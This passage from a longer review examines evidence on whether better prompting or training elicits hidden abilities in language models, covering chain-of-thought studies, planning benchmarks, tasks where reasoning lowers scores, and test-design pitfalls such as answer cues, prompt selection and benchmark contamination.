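One of Yue and colleagues' arguments is also weaker than it looks. They took two AIME problems, collected 16 solutions to each from a trained model, and found that the base model assigned those solutions about as high a probability per token as the ones it tended to write itself. But small differences per token compound over a long solution. If two solutions of 1,000 tokens have average probabilities per token of 1/1.1 and 1/1.2, the first is about 10³⁸ times more probable. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all correct solutions, which repeated sampling measures much more directly.

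### What would decide it

Part of the disagreement is over what "the base model can solve it" means. A program that typed random tokens would eventually solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim needs a limit on the number of attempts. A base model that needs a million attempts doesn't have the ability in any sense that matters to a user. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3%, but we can't conclude that it is zero. Researchers should therefore agree on the limit before testing.

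With a budget in place, the decisive cases would be problems that the base model never solves and the trained model solves reliably. The problems should be absent from the training set, and a program or an expert should check the full reasoning. The base model should get the best sampling method available, such as Karan and Du's, and as much computation as the trained model uses. Otherwise its failures could reflect poor elicitation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* shows that developers already measure base models somewhat like this. On hard problems it omits worked examples, because these can restrict how long a model reasons, and counts successes over many attempts, because successes can be rare.

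Another useful control would be to train the same model with rewards assigned at random. Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are correct, so any improvement would have to come from the model's existing tendencies. If most of the usual gain remained, that would be good evidence that training elicited an existing ability, at least for that model. If the gain disappeared, the accurate rewards used in normal training must have contributed something, though they could still have been selecting among solutions the base model already produced.

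The pass@k test can detect new ability. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried, while a version of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning did not.

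## Which kinds of task gain from better prompts

Hidden abilities matter to AGI forecasts only if they cover a good share of the work AGI would have to do. Critics of the hidden-abilities argument say they don't, because prompts such as "Let's think step by step" help with arithmetic, symbol puzzles and formal logic but do little for anything else. Some of the earliest evidence for this comes from "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners", the paper that made the phrase famous.

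### Two commonsense benchmarks

CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life. When Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, text-davinci-002's score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. With the standard answer cue "The answer is", the drop was larger, from 72.6% to 64.0%.

Neither prompt brought out much ability on the other benchmark, StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. With the standard answer cue, the plain prompt scored 54.3% and the phrase scored 52.3%, while guessing would score about 50%. With a different cue, the plain prompt scored 12.7% and the phrase scored 54.8%, but that gap came from the cue.

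Kojima and colleagues had expected this. Wei's team had already found that worked examples did not improve commonsense scores on Google's LaMDA, though they did improve StrategyQA scores on the much larger PaLM. Kojima and colleagues also argued that the model had improved in ways the scores did not show, because many of its chains of thought were logically correct or contained only mistakes a person could understand. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room".

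The reasoning is sensible, but the plain prompt had already given the right answer. The question requires judging which of several acceptable answers is the most natural, and the extra steps gave the model a chance to move away from the right one. In another example, about getting in shape, the model wrote a reasonable list of advice and then chose three of the five options. The scoring software takes the first capital letter it finds, which happened to be correct, so the benchmark could have counted this as a success.

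### A count across 110 papers

Two benchmarks and one model are a small sample. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern across the research literature. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for an immediate answer. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons, which they grouped by type of task.

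Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score across these three groups rose from 45.5 to 56.9, while the average across all the other groups rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because writing out steps uses more computation. A fair comparison would give the immediate-answer method the same amount, for example by pooling its answers to several prompts.

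The team then ran its own tests with 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The gains from chain of thought reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Chain of thought made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" split the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought. This is a crude test, since a model that writes an equation is already treating the question as mathematics, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

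There were some gains outside mathematics and logic. The team tested 14 models on 13 sets of questions about knowledge, common sense and "soft reasoning", meaning reasoning in ordinary language that goes beyond simple inferences. Of the 182 comparisons, 59 showed a statistically significant gain. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, where the gain came mainly from mathematical questions. Another ten were on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries. Researchers had designed both sets to need several steps of reasoning.

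Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. When a task outside that category improved, they often found a symbolic part in it. One set of questions on moral scenarios, for instance, requires the model to make two independent judgements and combine them. The explanation is plausible, but if every task that improves turns out to have a symbolic part, no result could disprove the claim that only symbolic tasks improve. The category averages are better evidence because they don't depend on how the team explained the exceptions.

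### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues also tried to find out which part of a problem the written steps help with. In one GSM8K question, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Finding the true number takes planning, which means setting up the equation 1.2x = 48, and then execution, which means solving it to get 40.

The team had models write each plan as a short computer program, or as logical formulas for logic problems. It then compared having the model answer immediately from the plan, having it work through the plan in steps, and handing the plan to software such as a Python interpreter.

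Models usually needed to carry out a plan step by step to score well, because having the plan alone did not account for most of the gain on many of the tasks. Having software carry out the plan worked better than either method in most settings. Sprague and colleagues concluded that chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

This weakens the argument for hidden abilities in one respect. If the phrase mainly brings out the ability to do sums without losing track, developers could have supplied that ability with a calculator. But the model also had the ability to turn the words into a program, which it had to do before any software could help. The experiment suggests that immediate answers hid both abilities, and that tools make up for weak execution better than written steps do.

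### Stacking blocks

Planning a sequence of actions is much closer to what people want from AGI than school arithmetic is. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested planning with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a program must rearrange blocks into a given arrangement. They focused on the easiest version, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only needs to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

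The prompts varied in generality. The most general was "let's think step by step". A "progression proof" prompt explained what makes a plan valid and annotated each action with the state before and after it. A universal Blocksworld prompt showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by taking every stack apart and then building the required stacks. The stacking prompt covered only the easy version of these problems. The table gives the percentage of 261 easy problems that each model solved.

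| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Progression proof | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Universal Blocksworld method | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking method | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

The phrase that had helped models solve hundreds more arithmetic problems helped GPT-4-Turbo solve five more problems here, GPT-4 three more and Claude 3 Opus one more. Prompts that spelled out a method did much better. Stechly and colleagues say that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the improvement, but in their own figures the universal method came within eight points of the stacking prompt on GPT-4 and beat it on Claude 3 Opus.

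The more damaging result is that accuracy fell drastically with every prompt tested as the stacks of blocks grew. The worked examples in the prompts had stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20. A person who understood the method would find 20 blocks tedious but no harder to understand than three. A conventional planning program solved every problem.

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that a chain of thought suits harder planning badly because it encourages the model to follow a single route, while many planning problems require trying several and backing out of the bad ones. That can't explain the failures on the easy stacks, which need no backtracking. The paper also found that models struggled to keep track of where the blocks were, which is a better explanation for those failures.

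Stechly and colleagues repeated the length test on longer versions of three puzzles from earlier work, using GPT-4-Turbo. With worked examples, the model made no mistakes on the coin puzzle for up to four flips, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 flips, or about 99.7% per step if each step succeeds independently. The gain from worked examples disappeared quickly as problems grew in the other two puzzles, joining the last letters of words and simplifying arithmetic expressions. In the letter puzzle, the model's answers still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

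The arithmetic puzzle used only single-digit numbers, and just 118 such sums have a single-digit answer. Every model tested got all 118 right, yet chain of thought still failed on longer expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that errors were not accumulating across steps, and that the models had failed to learn the method from the examples. This inference is too strong, because simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, and the 118 sums don't test either skill.

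Another finding from these experiments supports the hidden-abilities view. Models given examples with incorrect reasoning did almost as well as models given correct ones, scoring 96.8% against 98.9% on the coin puzzle and 48.2% against 51.1% on last letters. A model can't learn a correct method from faulty examples, so it must have learned the method for these puzzles in training. The experiments therefore show that the models had the abilities, but that these abilities failed on longer problems.

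### Tasks on which written reasoning lowers scores

So far the worst outcome has mostly been a small loss in performance. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for large losses by choosing six types of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think aloud.

One of these was learning an artificial grammar. The team generated strings of letters from 100 sets of hidden rules, showed a model 15 strings from one set, and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 75% and 29%. Reasoning first lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 8 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by about 6, but did not significantly change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

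OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a subset of the questions on which GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. The two models have different weights, so the 36-point gap does not isolate the harm from reasoning.

All six image-reading models that Liu and colleagues tested got worse at recognising faces when they reasoned in words. Reasoning also made models take up to 331% more rounds to learn labels that followed a simple rule with exceptions. Results on the other three types of task were mixed, and reasoning sometimes helped, for instance in spotting logical contradictions. The researchers suggest that people do badly at spotting contradictions because few of them know formal logic, while models have been trained on a lot of it.

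Step-by-step prompting can hurt performance on the more ordinary task of following instructions too. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on IFEval, 541 prompts with conditions that software can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models, and Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. On a second benchmark with more complicated instructions, every model did worse. Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that models often planned the content carefully and then forgot a simple condition, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. The losses varied a lot, even among strong models. On IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 79.5%.

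Training can produce the same trade-off. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) varied how long a model could reason during reinforcement learning. With longer limits, scores on competition mathematics rose, but accuracy at following instructions fell. The paper suggests this happens because a long chain of thought puts more text between the user's request and the answer, so the model is more likely to overlook a condition.

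The amount of reasoning seems to matter as well as its presence. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found this pattern on questions about what other people believe or intend, where models did best with a moderate amount of reasoning. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. The extra reasoning probably caused some of the errors, since limiting its length reduced the problem, though models may also think longer about hard questions. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some questions about simple physics and the scope of words, where the model's first answer was sometimes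 right.

These results weaken the case for "step by step" as a general method, but they are consistent with the idea that default set-ups hide abilities. GPT-4o was good at artificial grammars, and a tester who always asked for reasoning would have missed this. For a model that reasons by default, a better prompt may be one that stops the reasoning.

### Why the phrase adds less to newer models

The phrase now also helps less on the tasks where it used to work, partly because models no longer need it. Sprague and colleagues note that by 2024, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they had to compare it with another model. The survey of reasoning models reports that some continue to reason even when the prompt tells them to answer directly.

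Newer models also became better at answering immediately. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used questions from cognitive reflection tests, which are designed to bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. The ChatGPT models solved most of them even when told to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, although reasoning still helped. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a related finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length for a chain of thought gets shorter as models become more capable.

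On tasks that call for judgement, the phrase could make answers worse even in 2024. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with people's. When prompted with the phrase, GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasons, or gave them only after its score. When the researchers told it to give reasons first, it did, but its ratings still matched people's less well than with no such instruction.

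The measured benefit of adding a phrase to a prompt depends on how the testers ran the comparison. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in prompting and scoring could produce very different results from the same model. The average effect can therefore be small even when the phrase causes larger gains and losses on individual questions.

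The declining effect both supports and limits the hidden-abilities argument. Developers now train models to use the ability without a prompt, which confirms that it was worth bringing out. But these newer models' scores already include the gain, so it isn't further evidence that current scores are too low.

### The reply to the critics

Defenders of the argument can point out that written steps help most on problems in which each step depends on the last, as we would expect given that a model has a fixed number of layers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which introduced the method, lists as its first advantage that the model can spend more computation on problems that take more steps. A commonsense question that a person answers in one step gains little from the extra computation. On this reading, the critics have found which tasks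 one method helps with, and it would be surprising if it helped with all of them.

Tasks outside mathematics can also have steps that depend on one another. *SteP* (2023) tested a system that operates web pages on 45 tasks, including some that take several clicks and entries. The system did at least as well with chain of thought as without it on every task, though the tasks were small and artificial.

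Step-by-step prompting is also only one way to elicit an ability. Better wording and formatting raised GPT-3's scores on French translation and on word meanings, neither of which is mathematical. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed 63.6% of IFEval's conditions with a plain prompt, 57.7% with chain of thought, and 74.3% when the prompt had it check its own reasoning and answer. Llama 3 8B scored ten points lower with that last method than with a plain prompt, so it doesn't help every model either. Still, Sprague and colleagues measured how broadly chain of thought helps, and the critics need evidence about how broadly elicitation helps in general.

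The reply is least convincing for longer problems. If written steps make up for a lack of serial computation, a model that can follow a method for three blocks should be able to follow it for 20 by writing more steps. Stechly and colleagues found that models from early 2024 couldn't. Developers have since trained models to reason at far greater length, so those results are a poor guide to what models can do now. They are still good evidence about prompting, because the same prompt that brought out an ability on small problems failed to extend it to larger ones.

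### Tasks without checkable answers

Almost every result so far comes from questions with an answer key, which most cognitive work lacks. A manager deciding whom to hire, or a lawyer choosing how to open a case, may never find out whether another choice would have been better.

Sprague and colleagues included one benchmark with free-form responses, BiGGen Bench, in which another model grades each response from 1 to 5. They asked the models to plan each response before writing it and counted how often responses scored at least 4. Planning helped only slightly, even though the benchmark includes many reasoning questions. Planning may add little to open-ended writing, or the grading model may not have scored better responses higher. It is hard to tell which without an answer key.

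Training has the same difficulty, because the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models needs a way to mark solutions right or wrong. The economist Robin Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that recent gains have been fastest in mathematics and coding, and he finds it plausible that this is because people can verify results there more easily. He makes an exception for essays, which models also write very well, probably because developers first trained the models on huge collections of human writing.

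Hanson doubts that the gains will spread to other skills. People who learn mathematics best tend to learn other hard jobs well too, so a mathematics test is a reasonable way to choose candidates. But a country that trained its workers mainly in mathematics would not get rich, because the skill is in limited demand and does little for other trades. Hanson thinks training AI is more like training that country's workers. The gains should carry over if intelligence is mostly a few general ways of learning, but he thinks it is more likely a large collection of particular skills. In that case, a system trained to be superb at mathematics would still have to learn the other skills one by one. He expects AI to take decades to spread through most of the economy, even if it improves very rapidly at mathematics and coding.

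Part of his evidence is that the total wages of software engineers have not noticeably risen, although he says economists would predict a rise if AI had made programmers much more productive. Readers of the post objected that firms had been trying to adapt for only about six months and had not yet been through a yearly review or hiring plan. Others noted that colleagues still have to understand and approve any code that an AI writes. These are good objections. Slow adoption can hide a broad ability as easily as a narrow one, so wages are weak evidence about which abilities a model has.

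### What "broad" would have to mean

The number of benchmarks is a poor measure of breadth, because ten sets of short puzzles like those that Kojima and colleagues' phrase helped with may test little more than one skill. A better measure would sample from a list of what people do in their jobs.

The sample would need to include tasks that reward an immediate judgement, tasks with no answer key, and the same task at several lengths. Testers would also need a rule for choosing the set-up in advance, so that they can't pick the best result afterwards. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when a model should reason before following an instruction, and it recovered much of the accuracy lost to reasoning. Llama 3 8B, for example, went from 59.0% to 69.7%, though a plain prompt with no reasoning still did better.

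Better prompts might improve performance on many tasks and still leave AI far behind people on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, rather than move up a single scale. If they are right, an average gain across many tasks is little evidence of progress on the tasks AI still fails, and whether AI meets a definition of AGI that requires matching people across most cognitive work depends on those tasks.

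A narrower claim could also support the overhang argument. Suppose that current models already match people on most short tasks and fall short of AGI mainly because they can't finish long ones. The only hidden ability they would need is carrying out long sequences of dependent steps, which is the kind of task that gains most from written reasoning. The argument would then depend on whether better set-ups can get an existing model to solve long problems as well as short ones, and the block-stacking results are evidence that prompts alone did not do so in 2024.

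## How test design can exaggerate the gain

Even when a better prompt raises a score, part of the gain may come from the test's design. The gain is the difference between two scores, so it grows whenever the ordinary prompt scores lower than it should. It also grows when testers choose the best prompt after seeing the results, or when the test questions were in the model's training data.

### Two ways of asking for the answer

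Kojima and colleagues published enough detail to check the first of these problems. On eleven of their twelve benchmarks, they scored each prompt twice, once with an answer cue fitted to the question's format, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is", and once with the stock cue "The answer is". The table shows the plain prompt's score with each cue and how many percentage points "Let's think step by step" added.

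| Benchmark | Plain prompt, fitted cue (%) | Plain prompt, stock cue (%) | Gain, fitted cue | Gain, stock cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 74.6 | 78.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| AddSub | 72.2 | 77.0 | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 22.7 | 61.0 | 56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 12.5 | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| AQUA-RAT | 22.4 | 22.4 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 58.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 72.6 | −4.2 | −8.6 |
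| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.3 | 42.1 | −2.0 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 33.6 | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| Shuffled Objects | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 23.2 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 53.8 | 78.6 | 34.0 |

On StrategyQA, the phrase raised the score by 42.1 points with one cue and lowered it by 2.0 with the other. This difference arose almost entirely because the plain prompt's score changed with the cue. The same was true on Coin Flip, where the gain fell from 78.6 points to 34.0.

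Across the eleven benchmarks, the average gain is 23.8 points with the fitted cues and 15.6 with the stock cue. StrategyQA and Coin Flip, the only two with yes-or-no answers, account for nearly all of that difference. Without them, the averages are 15.7 and 15.5. The most cited gains, on GSM8K and MultiArith, hold up with the stock cue.

The stock cue isn't always fairer. On Date Understanding, it lowered the plain prompt's score by almost 16 points, which made the phrase look better. A fair tester would try several cues with each prompt and compare the prompts' best scores. Measured this way, the phrase gained 0.5 points on StrategyQA, 18.2 on Date Understanding, 28.2 on GSM8K and 37.6 on Coin Flip.

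Kojima and colleagues reported both sets of scores and did not claim a gain on StrategyQA. But their default scores came from the fitted cues, so anyone who copies only those scores will report a 42-point gain that doesn't exist.

### What a score below chance means

StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no questions. A model that guessed at random would almost certainly score between 47% and 53%. To score 12.7% while answering yes or no every time, it would have to get 87.3% of the questions wrong, which takes as much knowledge as getting that many right.

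It is much more likely that most of the outputs contained no answer the software could read. The software takes the first "yes" or "no" in the output, so a reply such as "It depends" can't be marked correct. If the model's readable answers were only guesses, about a quarter of its outputs were readable. The plain score of 12.8% on Coin Flip suggests the same.

A prompt that gets the model to say yes or no has elicited only an answer format. Testers can catch this by counting unreadable outputs separately from wrong answers. They can't rely on a score below chance to reveal the problem in every test format. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a reply that began with "Because" would count as answer B if the scorer read only the first letter. Replies like that can produce a score near chance, as a weak model's real attempts would.

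On GSM8K, chance is close to zero, so there is no such warning. Few-shot prompts are a better check because solved examples show the model what an answer should look like. Eight solved examples without written reasoning raised the MultiArith score by 16 points and the GSM8K score by 5. Answer format could therefore explain only that much of the phrase's gains of 61 and 30 points.

### Choosing the prompt on the test questions

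Kojima and colleagues compared their 16 phrases on the same MultiArith questions that supply the paper's headline figure, which probably inflates the best phrase's score by a few points at most. They didn't use GSM8K to compare the phrases, so the gain there doesn't have this bias.

A smaller flaw is that the team tested the nine phrases that encourage reasoning in April and May 2022, but the misleading and unrelated ones in August. They used OpenAI's online service, which could have changed in between.

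Selecting the best prompt exaggerates the gain more when there are many prompts, few questions and small differences between the prompts. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers who claimed models could learn a task from a handful of examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the wording around that handful. They use "true few-shot learning" to mean that the tester has only those few examples.

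They tried this on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge in which a model completes sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". They tested about 12 candidate wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact, on nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion weights. To choose a wording using five examples, they showed the model four, checked how much probability it gave to the right answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. A second selection method did no better.

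The wordings they chose this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones in hindsight. They beat an average wording but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between average and best. With the largest GPT-3, the leave-one-out method picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Having up to 40 examples did not consistently improve results in the smaller models, the only ones on which the team tested this. A model with a wording picked in hindsight often beat a larger one whose wording was picked using the five examples.

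Part of the 5 to 7 points is probably also luck. Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best wording using the same test questions they scored it on. There were only about 120 questions for each kind of fact, so a wording could easily come out ahead by chance. Their figure is therefore a good estimate of how much choosing a wording in hindsight can inflate a published score, but not of how much ability a tester with five examples misses.

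This criticism seriously weakens claims about how well a model performs from a few examples, because an ordinary user doesn't have the labelled questions that guided the search for the prompt. It doesn't affect the claim that a model has an ability, however long the search took, provided the prompt works on new questions.

### Trivial changes of wording

Choosing the best prompt can raise a score substantially because small changes in wording can have large effects. Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts that differed by a single comma performed very differently. In Kojima and colleagues' results on MultiArith, adding "(arabic numerals)" to the cue lowered the plain prompt's score by five points, and shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered that prompt's score by 21. If two wordings ask for the same thing and get different scores, neither score on its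 own measures the model's ability. The average and spread over several wordings would be a better measure.

Wordings also don't always carry over between models. Perez and colleagues found that the best wordings in hindsight carried over reasonably well between models of similar size, but wordings chosen from a few examples carried over less well. Kojima and colleagues ranked their 16 phrases only on text-davinci-002, so the order could differ on another model. In their tests of two older models, worked examples did better than "Let's think step by step" on one and worse on the other. Comparing models with one fixed prompt therefore favours whichever model the prompt happens to suit.

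### Misleading prompts that work

If a model follows a prompt because it understands the request, it should do worse when the request is senseless. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompts before running the tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Some asked the right question, such as "Can we infer that" followed by the second sentence. Others asked whether the text was sports news, or put a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long between the two sentences.

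Most models were lightly trained on between 4 and 256 examples, so their results don't come from prompting alone. The largest GPT-3 was given the examples in its prompt instead. Irrelevant prompts worked as well as sensible ones for every model and every number of examples. With 16 examples, GPT-3 did about equally well with sensible, irrelevant and misleading prompts. Most of the other models did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading prompt, though the kind varied by model.

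The models were much more sensitive to the choice of answer words than to the meaning of the instructions. "Yes" and "no" worked best. This fits the StrategyQA result, where changing the answer cue made a difference of more than 40 points.

The instruction probably added little because the examples had already shown the models what to do. Without examples, all the models performed close to chance except T0, a family trained to follow instructions. The smallest T0 model did as well with misleading prompts as with sensible ones. The version with the most instruction training performed differently with different kinds of prompt, although Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with the absurd ones. More instruction training may make models respond more to what a prompt means, but this is thin evidence for it.

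Kojima and colleagues borrowed these categories for their 16 phrases but found that none of the misleading or unrelated ones helped. The two findings are compatible because Kojima and colleagues gave the model no examples. Their phrase alone had to get the model to write out its steps, which a remark about a restaurant doesn't do.

They also found a case in which format seemed to matter more than subject. Worked examples from CommonsenseQA did far worse than the phrase on MultiArith but nearly matched it on AQUA-RAT, scoring 31.9% against 33.5%. AQUA-RAT is multiple choice, like CommonsenseQA, while MultiArith requires a numerical answer.

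### Questions a model has seen before

A gain from prompting can also come from memorized solutions rather than reasoning. GSM8K includes written solutions, and if these were in a model's training text, asking it to work step by step could lead it to recite one. The model would still fail with the plain prompt, so the gain would look like a hidden reasoning ability.

Training on the test questions is unlikely to explain the original GSM8K result. OpenAI published GSM8K in late 2021, and text-davinci-002 was trained on data only up to June of that year. OpenAI made both the benchmark and the model, so we can't entirely rule out earlier exposure. MultiArith, however, dates from 2015, so it had years to spread across the web.

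The risk is greater for later models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured it with a new test, GSM1k, designed to match GSM8K. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Others checked the problems by solving them without seeing the answers, and the team kept 1,205 after matching the size of the answers to GSM8K's. People asked to pick the GSM1k problem out of a set of five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. Harder questions therefore can't explain a model's lower score on GSM1k.

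The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while the Claude, GPT and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked questions are only part of the explanation. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. One Mistral-based model's score dropped a lot without signs that the questions were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar data or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark. Either would tune the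 model to the test, much as a researcher can tune a prompt to it.

An easier check is to change the numbers in existing questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test that separates reasoning errors from calculation errors. Models make more calculation errors as numbers grow, so a lower score on altered questions needn't mean the model had memorised the originals. With the first level of changes, reasoning errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but by only about 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini.

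New numbers shouldn't make a problem easier to reason about, so the 2-point falls are a rough measure of the noise. A 1-point gap is within that noise, while the gaps for Gemma and Mistral are suggestive. Altered questions can also fail to detect memorisation. Zhang and colleagues note that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, and a model that has memorised the method for a question would still pass. This may be why Phi-3 Mini did well on altered questions even though the Phi family did badly on newly written ones.

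Zhang and colleagues tested models available up to July 2024, and the strongest showed almost no drop. The team attributes this to strong enough models learning to solve such problems even if they have seen the test. Mistral Large supports this explanation, since it was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Newer models are harder to check this way because the team promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, and once the questions are public, they can end up in training text. The result also covers only school arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether harder and more recent benchmarks have leaked.

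### Studies that understate ability

A weak baseline exaggerates a gain and understates what the model can do, and many published studies report only a weak baseline. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines how common this is. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of that audit, which was first posted in May.

They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models dated January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model it tested from the score of the best model publicly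 available at the time.

The median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Of 3,868 papers from 2026, 185 tested no model better than GPT-3.5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Fewer than one in five of the papers whose full text the researchers could read gave the date of the tests, so for the rest they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. It was 3.52 for the 746 scored papers that stated a date. The typical study tested a model behind the best available, but perhaps not by a full generation.

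The audit also checked whether papers reported how the tests were set up. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had access to any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

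A study that runs a strong model with its reasoning switched off may well leave one of the model's abilities hidden. A study of GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of what the best current models can do, but the abilities it misses aren't hidden, because the newer models have different weights and other people have already tested them. The audit measures the use of old models far better than the use of weak set-ups, since researchers may have used reasoning mode without mentioning it in their paper.

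Gringras and Salahshoor illustrated how weak choices could add up using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and reduced it to 9.9% in nine multiplicative steps. Only three of the steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates from related comparisons, so we can't use the example to measure how large a gap poor elicitation causes.

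The audit did not rerun any studies, so it does not show how many conclusions would change with a better model or set-up. It did check whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier, as we would expect if outdated tests were causing the pessimism. After allowing for field, year and journal, the gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

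## How large the gap between default and best performance is

The overall size of the elicitation gap is hard to measure because points on different benchmarks aren't comparable. A better set-up can raise one score by 20 points and another by 5, but the 5-point gain may be harder to get. One way to compare gains is to estimate how much more a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the better set-up.

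### Converting a gain into training compute

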